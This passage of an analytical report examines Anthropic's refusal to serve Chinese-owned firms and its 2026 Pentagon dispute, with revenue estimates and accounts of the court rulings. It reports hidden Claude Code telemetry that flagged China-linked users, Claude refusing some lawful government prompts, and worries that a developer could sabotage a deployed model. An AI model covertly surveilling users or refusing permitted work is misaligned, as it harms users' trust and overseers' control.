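The estimate of "low hundreds of millions" comes from an unnamed executive who briefed the Financial Times. The executive also accepted that some of the business would go to rivals (Hughes, 2025, *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups*). Nearly six months later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had chosen to forgo "several hundred million dollars in revenue" (2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

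Neither the earlier figure of "low hundreds of millions" nor the chief executive's later "several hundred million" came with a stated period. The money could be what these customers had already paid, what they were paying per year, or what Anthropic expected them to pay in future. No one outside the company appears to have checked either figure. The later figure sounds larger, which may reflect the company's growth between the two statements, or just looser wording from a chief executive who was trying to persuade Washington of his company's patriotism.

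Amodei also described the customers more narrowly than the rule does, writing of "firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party". The rule depends only on ownership, so it covers a Chinese-owned toy retailer as well as a defense supplier.

Anthropic's later accounts help narrow down what the executive could have meant. The company had revenue of $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025. In the third quarter it had $1.382 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). These figures imply revenue of about $2.1 billion in the eight months before the cutoff. If Chinese-controlled companies had already paid Anthropic $200 million, that would have been almost a tenth of its revenue, which seems like a lot for customers who had to sign up through foreign subsidiaries. The executive more likely meant a yearly rate or a forecast.

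Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at over $5 billion in August 2025. A loss of $100 million a year would be 2% of that, and $300 million would be 6%. By February 2026, when Amodei gave his figure, the run rate had reached $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). If "several hundred million" means $300 million to $500 million, the loss was 2% to 4% of that. But Anthropic made the decision when it was much smaller, so the comparison with August revenue is a better measure of what it was willing to give up.

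In hindsight, the forgone revenue could be much larger. Anthropic's revenue from October 2025 to September 2026 was about $35 billion. If Chinese-controlled companies had remained at 4% of sales as its other sales grew, they would have brought in about $1.4 billion in that period. Anthropic could hardly have foreseen this, since its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. The $1.4 billion is therefore weak evidence of its motives, but it is a better indication than $200 million of the size of the market it left.

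The profit Anthropic gave up was smaller than any of these figures. If it had a 40% margin and resold 70% of the computing capacity, refusing $200 million of sales would have cost it $24 million in profit. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, told AFP that the immediate commercial effect might be "modest" because US developers already faced barriers in the Chinese market and the companies concerned had been choosing local models.

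### Which of the reasons also serve the business

Anthropic's main stated concern was that Chinese-owned subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that end up serving China's military and intelligence services. Semafor cited a Wall Street Journal report that many Chinese companies were helping the army adopt advanced technology for uses ranging from designing underwater drones to making combat decisions. Refusing these customers doesn't directly earn Anthropic anything, but it did spare the company some embarrassment. According to Amodei, the Pentagon had designated some of the firms as Chinese Military Companies, and Anthropic had signed its own Pentagon contract only two months before the cutoff.

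Anthropic also argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence agencies. If so, Anthropic can't rely on a customer's promise to use Claude only for harmless work, because the customer may not be free to keep it. This would explain why the company refused customers outright instead of restricting how they used Claude.

Amodei had earlier favored restricting how China used American AI. According to *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude's account bans (袁, 2026), he told the podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025 that American companies could offer China AI through an API for purposes such as drug research and energy, while limiting military and other high-risk uses. The rule Anthropic announced seven months later made no exception for purposes like drug research, so a Chinese-owned drug company in Singapore lost access along with other Chinese-controlled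 companies.

The most commercial of the reasons is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers to a very large number of questions. The competitor can copy some of Claude's abilities this way for much less than Anthropic spent developing them. Distillation also raises a safety concern, because the copy may lack the controls that Anthropic built into the original. But a developer with no opinion about China or safety would still want to stop rivals from copying its main product.

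The cutoff could protect enough sales from cheap copies of Anthropic's models to offset all the revenue it gives up. Suppose Anthropic expected to sell $10 billion of services over the next year (an invented figure). If refusing $200 million of business kept cheap copies from taking 2% of those sales, the revenue protected would equal the revenue refused.

However, distillation doesn't explain why the rule is so broad. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent develop their own models, but most Chinese-owned companies don't, and a Chinese-owned shipping firm is no threat to Claude. Anthropic could have refused only the AI developers and kept much of the revenue. The best commercial defense of the broader rule is that it is easier to administer, because a harmless-looking affiliate could pass Claude's answers to a sister company that trains models. That might justify refusing all of Tencent's subsidiaries,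 but it is a weak reason to refuse the shipping firm.

The worry about distillation seems to have been well founded. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. As 袁 points out, both the numbers and the attribution come from Anthropic. If they are right, the ownership rule also has limits, because a company that lies to open an account could also lie about its shareholders.

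A separate incident supports the military and intelligence argument. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it identified a Chinese state-backed group that had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations worldwide, a few of them successfully. This account also rests on the company's word. It suggests that Chinese state hackers wanted Claude, but not that they got it through a subsidiary in Singapore.

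### Chip controls and credit in Washington

The cutoff was consistent with views Amodei had expressed publicly for months. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones, he published an essay arguing that people had exaggerated the model's cost advantage and that the US should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted his support for technology sanctions.

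Anthropic loses little by supporting chip export controls, which slow its Chinese competitors and cost chipmakers such as Nvidia sales. Until September 2025, a critic could have said that Amodei wanted Nvidia to give up Chinese customers while his own company kept serving subsidiaries of Chinese companies. By cutting them off, Anthropic accepted the kind of loss it was urging on others, which makes its support for the controls more believable.

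Anthropic also acted when Washington welcomed a tough line on China. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* described growing scrutiny of the military uses of AI and wider calls for tighter export controls. The executive who briefed the Financial Times presented the policy as support for "US leadership in AI", according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. Anthropic had reason to want goodwill, since Trump administration officials complained the same month about its refusal to allow domestic surveillance.

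In February 2026, Amodei cited the forgone revenue in his statement explaining why Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms. He listed it with the company's support for chip controls and its action against Chinese cyberattacks as evidence that Anthropic defended America's lead in AI even when doing so was against the company's "short-term interest". The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

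Anthropic's executives may still have hoped that the cutoff would earn them goodwill in the government, which would have lowered the net cost they foresaw. But they could not have expected much, because their disputes with the administration were about other subjects, such as state regulation of AI.

### The case against the rule

When asked about the rule at a briefing, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the situation but that China opposes turning technology and trade into political issues and weapons. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, responded to the rule within hours by releasing tools to help Claude's customers switch to its GLM-4.5 model. It offered 20 million free tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure usage) and a package for programmers at a fraction of Claude's price, Tom's Hardware reported. Alibaba had made OpenAI's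 users a similar offer in 2024, after the API block.

Critics can argue from this that the rule strengthens the companies it is supposed to hold back. Each customer who leaves Claude for GLM brings Zhipu money and practical feedback, and probably won't return even if Anthropic lifts the rule. Anthropic also can no longer see what the customer is doing, whereas it could monitor a paying account and close it after a violation. Zhang Guobin, a commentator quoted in 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *從禁運芯片到封禁賬號* (2026), a Russian state news report, made a related prediction about the account bans of mid-2026, saying that restrictions can't remove the demand and only push it out of regulators' sight, while open models, which anyone can download, get a strategic opportunity.

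This argument is strongest if the Chinese models are nearly as good as Claude. In that case the refused companies lose little, China's military loses nothing, and Anthropic's rivals gain customers. The Decoder took roughly this view in 2025, expecting the rule to have a real impact in China only once American developers could use their better chips to train models on a much larger scale than Chinese developers could.

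But Chinese companies and programmers went to a lot of trouble to keep using Claude, which they probably wouldn't have done if GLM were just as good. In mid-2026 the Financial Times found that companies including Ant Financial, an Alibaba affiliate, still had indirect access, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Wired reported a market in accounts and access for users in China. This evidence also supports the critics on enforcement, because a rule that large companies can evade for months mainly excludes the companies that choose to obey it.

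A company that keeps using Claude through an intermediary usually keeps paying for it, and Anthropic gets at least part of the money. To that extent, Anthropic had not yet lost the revenue it said it would give up. This could be true even if it enforced the rule as well as it could.

Anthropic has tightened its enforcement. It began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, and it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users filed about 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed its decision in about 42,000 of them. These totals cover every kind of violation worldwide, so they don't measure how many Chinese-controlled companies Anthropic caught.

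Some of Anthropic's methods damaged its reputation more than the bans did. Programmers found that Claude Code contained hidden code that flagged users who seemed to have links to China and reported them to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee confirmed this, described the code as an experimental anti-abuse measure dating from March, and promised to remove it, Sputnik reported. Zhang contrasted the secrecy with Anthropic's public commitments to transparency. The criticism is fair regardless of its source, because the code ran on the computers of people who had no way of knowing about it, including customers who had broken no rule.

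In the autumn of 2026, 袁 noticed changes to Claude that seemed to contradict Anthropic's policy. Claude had gained an interface in simplified Chinese, and its payment page offered UnionPay, a Chinese card network, and let some users select China as their billing region. Many Chinese speakers live in countries that Anthropic serves, which could explain the language and perhaps the cards. The billing region is harder to explain, but its appearance on a form doesn't mean the policy changed.

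### Would the law have required it anyway?

A refusal costs a developer revenue only if the sale would have been legal. Anthropic's cutoff was probably voluntary for most of the customers it covered, although the "legal, regulatory, and security risks" it cited for its existing bans on the four countries could suggest that it had little choice. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to warn investors about anything that might seriously hurt the business. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, one of those warnings is that future orders, laws or regulations could restrict Anthropic from serving customers associated with China. Anthropic would not describe this as a future risk if a general ban had already been in force when it filed, a year after the cutoff.

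Two existing rules come closer. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits the transfer of certain kinds of data to partners, suppliers, employees and investors with particular links to China. It may require Anthropic to renegotiate contracts. But the rule governs who receives protected data, and as Zhou describes it, it would not stop a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore from paying for help with its software.

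The other is an export control that the Commerce Department imposed in June 2026, restricting exports of two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to the entire world. Anthropic suspended access for all customers and restored it after the government lifted the restrictions. The restrictions would have cut off Chinese-controlled companies too, but they came nine months after Anthropic's own rule and applied only temporarily to two models. They show that the government can use export law to control access to a model, which was much less clear in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported concern that such restrictions could hurt the finances of the entire US industry.

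Anthropic's executives may have expected Congress or the Commerce Department to ban these sales within two years. If so, they were giving up perhaps $400 million in total, not $200 million a year indefinitely, and would get credit for going first. The cutoff also reduced Anthropic's legal risk in the meantime, because a developer with fewer Chinese-owned customers is less likely to break export law by accident. That risk is real for Anthropic, which disclosed in the filing that its compliance measures had sometimes failed and that it had reported its own violations to the authorities.

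The filing doesn't show how much business with Chinese-controlled companies remains. It attributes 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who broke Anthropic's rules, but it does not identify them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) noted. 袁 assumes that Chinese users supplied a considerable part of this revenue, which is plausible but a guess.

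The behavior of other developers is better evidence about Anthropic's motives than any of these figures. OpenAI and Google also had models worth copying, and they faced the same prospect of new export rules and the same political mood in Washington. If those were sufficient reasons to refuse every Chinese-owned customer, at least one of the two companies should have done so by September 2025, and neither had. The comparison is imperfect because Claude was especially popular with programmers, and Anthropic may have had more to lose from distillation and fewer Chinese-owned customers to lose. Still, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic's leaders cared more than their competitors about keeping AI away from the Chinese state and were willing to give up some revenue to do it.

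## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic rejected Pentagon terms that would have allowed the use of its models for "all lawful purposes", because it would not give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts. One ruled that the government had illegally punished the company, but the other ruled that the Pentagon could lawfully exclude it.

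### What Anthropic sold, and the two uses it barred

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Amodei, Anthropic was the first developer of frontier models, the most capable kind, to put them on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The July 2025 agreement, capped at $200 million, was to run for two years and cover integrating AI across the department.

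Much of the military's use of Claude went through other companies. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on partners' platforms since March 2025, and defense contractors built Claude into their own products. An order to remove Claude would therefore disrupt many contracts to which Anthropic was not a party.

Anthropic gave these customers looser rules than it gave the public. By January 2026 it allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", but it did not bar partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, which Amodei called vital to the defense of democracy.

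The weapons restriction also let Claude help choose targets, as long as a person stayed involved in the decision to strike. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in American targeting systems and about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International had called the strike an unlawful US attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said that Anthropic didn't know whether Claude had played a part, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. Anthropic's refusal was therefore much narrower than the refusal Google's staff wanted in 2018.

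Anthropic could not enforce even these two restrictions. Once it delivered a model, it could not alter it, shut it down, or see the military's prompts. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for the prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The restrictions were promises by the customer, and if an agency had secretly broken them, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak.

### The Pentagon's case

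The dispute began in autumn 2025 during talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow any lawful use. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth required all the department's AI contracts to include a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

The Pentagon argued that the law already sets the limits. The Constitution and several statutes restrict surveillance of Americans. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. In the Pentagon's view, Anthropic's restrictions were redundant if they repeated these rules, and if they went further, a company was forbidding the military to do things that Congress and the department had chosen to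 allow.

Hegseth complained most angrily about who decides, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Like the officials who had complained about Anthropic's limits on law enforcement, he could argue that the government, unlike a supplier, answers to the public. Someone who thinks both restrictions are wise could still accept this objection, because another supplier could use the same power to obstruct the defense of an ally it disliked.

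The Pentagon also needed a supplier it could rely on in a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said he was worried when Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. He was also worried because, he said, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to another contractor. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. In court, the government added that Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the commercial version.

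There is no evidence that any of these incidents stopped a military mission. But "mass surveillance" has no obvious threshold, and an officer shouldn't have to find out during an operation how a supplier defines it. Canceling Anthropic's contract would not have removed this problem, because other contractors' products also used Claude.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do. Amodei gave the example of commercial data that agencies can buy without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model could combine the records into a full picture of the life of every person in the country. Critics of OpenAI's contract later raised the same issue of commercial data.

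Anthropic deliberately made its surveillance restriction stricter than the law. Its best defense against the charge of overruling Congress was that it claimed control only over its own product. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told him that the department had many to choose from, so Anthropic had little power to veto what the Pentagon did. But replacing Claude would take months, and the Pentagon's objection had more force during that time.

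Anthropic's main argument about weapons concerned reliability. Amodei wrote that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and told Michael that the proposed limits reflected how these particular models behave and fail. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted. He made a similar argument about surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

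The Pentagon could reply that it can judge Claude's reliability for itself, because it tests each version before using it, with prompts that imitate real tasks. But a mistake by an autonomous weapon could kill soldiers or civilians who never agreed to take the risk, which gives the manufacturer a reason to withhold the product as well as to warn the buyer. A warning from Anthropic would have been enough if the only danger were that Claude would disappoint the buyer.

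The reliability argument will weaken as the technology improves, as will Microsoft's objection to error-prone facial recognition. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". His objection to mass surveillance will not weaken with better technology. The surveillance restriction is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders value, while the weapons restriction may mostly reflect their view of the current technology.

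To Anthropic's knowledge, neither restriction had slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Keeping the restrictions therefore meant little loss for the Pentagon and few lost existing sales for Anthropic, and the two sides were arguing about future uses.

### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

From December to early March, Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language in emails that the court later found consistently respectful. In public, the two sides were less polite. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against democracies' abuse of AI. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

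Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

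Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a cloud company that sold storage to the Army from hosting Claude for a hospital. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

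Anthropic published its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* the same day, promising to sue and saying that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It told customers that Hegseth had no authority to ban unrelated business and that a designation could affect only their use of Claude on Pentagon contracts.

In an internal message that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for the message's tone. The US was by then at war with Iran, and he offered to keep supplying Claude to the military at nominal cost until it had a replacement.

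Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that day.

### Two designations and the removal of Claude

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code, enacted in 2010, lets the defense secretary shut a supplier out of sensitive national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives federal agency heads a similar power, now in section 4713 of the procurement code. Its definition of supply chain risk covers tampering by any person.

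A company challenges a decision under the 2018 Act directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. But Anthropic had to challenge the section 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February in a trial court, and it chose the one in Northern California. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Northern California district court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 Act |
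| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked all three measures while the case continued | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful retaliation | 25 September: exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Who won | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon |

Most agencies had begun to comply long before either court ruled. Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and others started cutting off Claude within days. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. By early October the Pentagon had told the BBC that it no longer used them. It had also removed Claude from the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that grew out of the program Google left in 2018.

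### Judge Lin's rulings

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin granted the March injunction and wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed that it contained dozens of factual errors. The injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to switch to another developer by lawful means (Lin, 2026).

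In August, Lin examined the evidence that Anthropic was a security risk. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic submitted evidence that it lacked the access to do this once a model was deployed, and the government did not contest that evidence. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could try the same thing, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. That left only the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

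To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to prove that its public statements were a substantial motive for the penalties. The government could have won by proving that it would have imposed the penalties even without those statements. Lin found strong evidence of this motive in the officials' own words. Michael had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance".

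The government's best answer was that Anthropic had talked about AI safety for years without being penalized, and was penalized only after it rejected a contract term. Lin replied that the restrictions also predated the penalties, and that the Pentagon had praised the company and cleared it for classified work while they were in force. Her reply is incomplete, because the Pentagon's demand to remove the restrictions was new. But the government also had to justify why the penalties were so broad, and a dispute over military contracts doesn't explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude.

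Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before penalizing it. She held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, so a company that openly insists on contract terms doesn't qualify as an adversary. Hegseth also had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, and she found no sign that he had done so. The government conceded that no law authorized his ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

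The government won on a few points, including Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. The company otherwise won a clear victory, and MeriTalk reported that Lin permanently blocked the designation.

Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticize the Pentagon publicly. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, noted that Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. Another developer that refused the same terms in private would have a weaker free speech claim and would have to rely more on the statute and on its right to a fair procedure.

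### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the request for a rehearing

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it refused in April to suspend the exclusion, after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Those who filed briefs for Anthropic included former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

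At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that Claude's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of its developer, might justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model a "fundamental black box".

Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk in continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), they stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military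 operation.

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not to punish the company for supporting AI regulation. The judges also decided that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

The courts reached opposite results partly because they were judging different measures. Lin ruled on a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government's own lawyers would not defend. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is much easier to connect to a military need. It also applied a law whose definition doesn't require an adversary. Lin saw no emergency that excused the lack of advance notice, while the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency.

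But the two courts also interpreted the same events differently. Lin looked for a reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. The majority was willing to count a model that might decline a lawful order as a risk, even if nobody had secretly tampered with it. A commander might reasonably see little difference between sabotage and refusal. The weakness of the majority's view is that the Pentagon knew about Claude's usual refusals when it bought the product, and a buyer who dislikes a known feature can normally stop buying.

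Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, dissented. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, raised a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors uncertain.

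On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

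The court had not acted on the request by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favorable to the executive. The court appears not to have decided by early December. Unless it changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated business with Pentagon contractors.

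### What Anthropic could have expected to lose

Two days before Anthropic refused, Hegseth had warned of almost everything that he and Trump then ordered, so Anthropic can't claim it expected to lose only a $200 million contract. Its executives could still have doubted that he would carry out the whole threat, or that it would survive in court.

They had good reasons for doubt. No US government had ever publicly applied the label to an American company. Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and his alternative threat was to force the company to keep supplying the military. The negotiations were still friendly. Anthropic published its legal argument against the wider ban within hours of Hegseth's post, so its lawyers had probably already concluded that the worst part of the threat was illegal.

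A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the unlikely outcomes matter. Suppose Anthropic saw a 50% chance of losing only the contract, worth $100 million in revenue over the next year. It also saw a 35% chance of a designation limited to Pentagon work, which would cost $500 million because contractors would also have to drop Claude, and a 15% chance of a full boycott that lasted long enough to cost $3 billion. The expected loss would be $675 million, almost seven times the loss from the contract alone, and two-thirds of it would come from the boycott.

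If the chance of a boycott was only 5%, and losing just the contract was correspondingly more likely, the expected loss would fall to $385 million. Either figure is large next to the contract but modest next to Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $14 billion that month. (In court, Anthropic later put the possible damage from the full measures at "multiple billions" in 2026 alone, though it had an interest in a high estimate.)

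But an average understates the worst case. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, and they also sell Claude and supply much of the computing power behind it. If they had obeyed Hegseth's order literally, Anthropic might not have survived in its existing form. To run even a small risk of that, Anthropic must have either cared a great deal about the two restrictions or been very confident in its legal position.

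Anthropic may also have expected a deal. It had already conceded most of its restrictions, and the two sides were still exchanging drafts on 4 March. If its executives saw an even chance of settling before any penalty took effect, the expected loss in the first calculation would drop from $675 million to about $340 million.

That explanation fits the refusal on 26 February better than the days afterward. Once Trump and Hegseth had issued their orders, Anthropic knew the penalty and still kept both restrictions. The government later argued in court that it would have worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever contract Anthropic signed, which suggests that giving in might not have protected the company. But Anthropic didn't know that at the time. On 4 March the Pentagon's chief negotiator told it by email that a deal was close, so it had reason to think that a further concession would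 end the dispute.

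## What the Pentagon dispute cost Anthropic

Adding up the separate losses from the Pentagon dispute gives a very rough estimate of $110 million to $1.4 billion in lost revenue for Anthropic in 2026, before counting any gains. In March 2026, Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, told a court that the government's measures could cut that year's revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". By late May, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had more than tripled. Neither fact is a good measure of what the dispute cost, because Rao was describing penalties that a judge soon blocked, and most of the growth would probably have happened without the dispute.

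Very little of the evidence for these losses comes from measurement. The rest consists of forecasts made before any loss occurred and reports by Anthropic or another party of events such as a customer leaving.

### The declarations of March 2026

When Anthropic sued on 9 March, it filed sworn statements from its executives. In his, Rao said that projects worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue might be at risk in work connected to the Department of Defense alone. His forecast of "multiple billions" covered the entire business, after adjusting for "how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading" of the government's actions, as quoted in Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*.

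A customer taking the maximal reading would have obeyed Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. A bank with one small Pentagon contract, for example, would have stopped using Claude entirely. But on 24 March the government's lawyer told the court that the ban had no legal effect, and two days later Judge Lin blocked the measures. After that, customers had much less reason to take the maximal reading. Rao's narrower forecast held up better because the D.C. Circuit left Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work in place.

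Press reports gave $5 billion both as Anthropic's possible loss and as its total sales since it began selling its models. The company's later accounts fit the second reading. Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025, so its all-time sales would have passed $5 billion around the end of that year. A $5 billion loss would have been more than a third of its run-rate revenue in February, and Rao was quoted as forecasting only "multiple billions".

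Anthropic had a reason to stress the harm, because a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without one. Rao told the court that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse". But lying in a sworn declaration is a crime, and the government didn't contest everything in Anthropic's declarations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it was undisputed that defense contractors had begun to review their reliance on Claude and that many were looking to end it.

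Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said one customer had paused a $15 million deal and others were holding up deals worth $80 million because they wanted the right to cancel. Anthropic told the court that customers had delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total, some prospective clients had pulled out of negotiations, and some existing clients had ended their contracts. More than a hundred business customers had written to ask what the government's actions meant for them.

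These are reported events, but delaying a deal does not forfeit all of its revenue. If the $15 million deal covered a year of service and the customer signed two months late, Anthropic lost $2.5 million in 2026 revenue. The $80 million is harder to assess. Anthropic could have kept all of it by granting the cancellation rights, provided the customers stayed. It would still have been worse off, because it commits to buying computing power years ahead, and contracts that customers can cancel at any time are a poor basis for such commitments.

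### Federal agencies and their contractors

Anthropic's most certain loss is the Pentagon contract. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over the contract's two years, it would have paid Anthropic about $8.3 million a month, or $83 million from March to December 2026. But it may have planned to spend far less. On OpenAI's similar contract, it committed just under $2 million at the start.

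Anthropic expected much more from the public sector as a whole. Thiyagu Ramasamy, another of its executives, told the court that the company had projected several hundred million dollars of annual recurring revenue from this business in 2026 and billions of dollars over five years. He also said that this revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January. Revenue that grows this quickly was probably small to begin with, so the growth is a poor guide to the rest of the year. But Anthropic made the projection before the lawsuit, which makes it more credible than a forecast prepared for the case.

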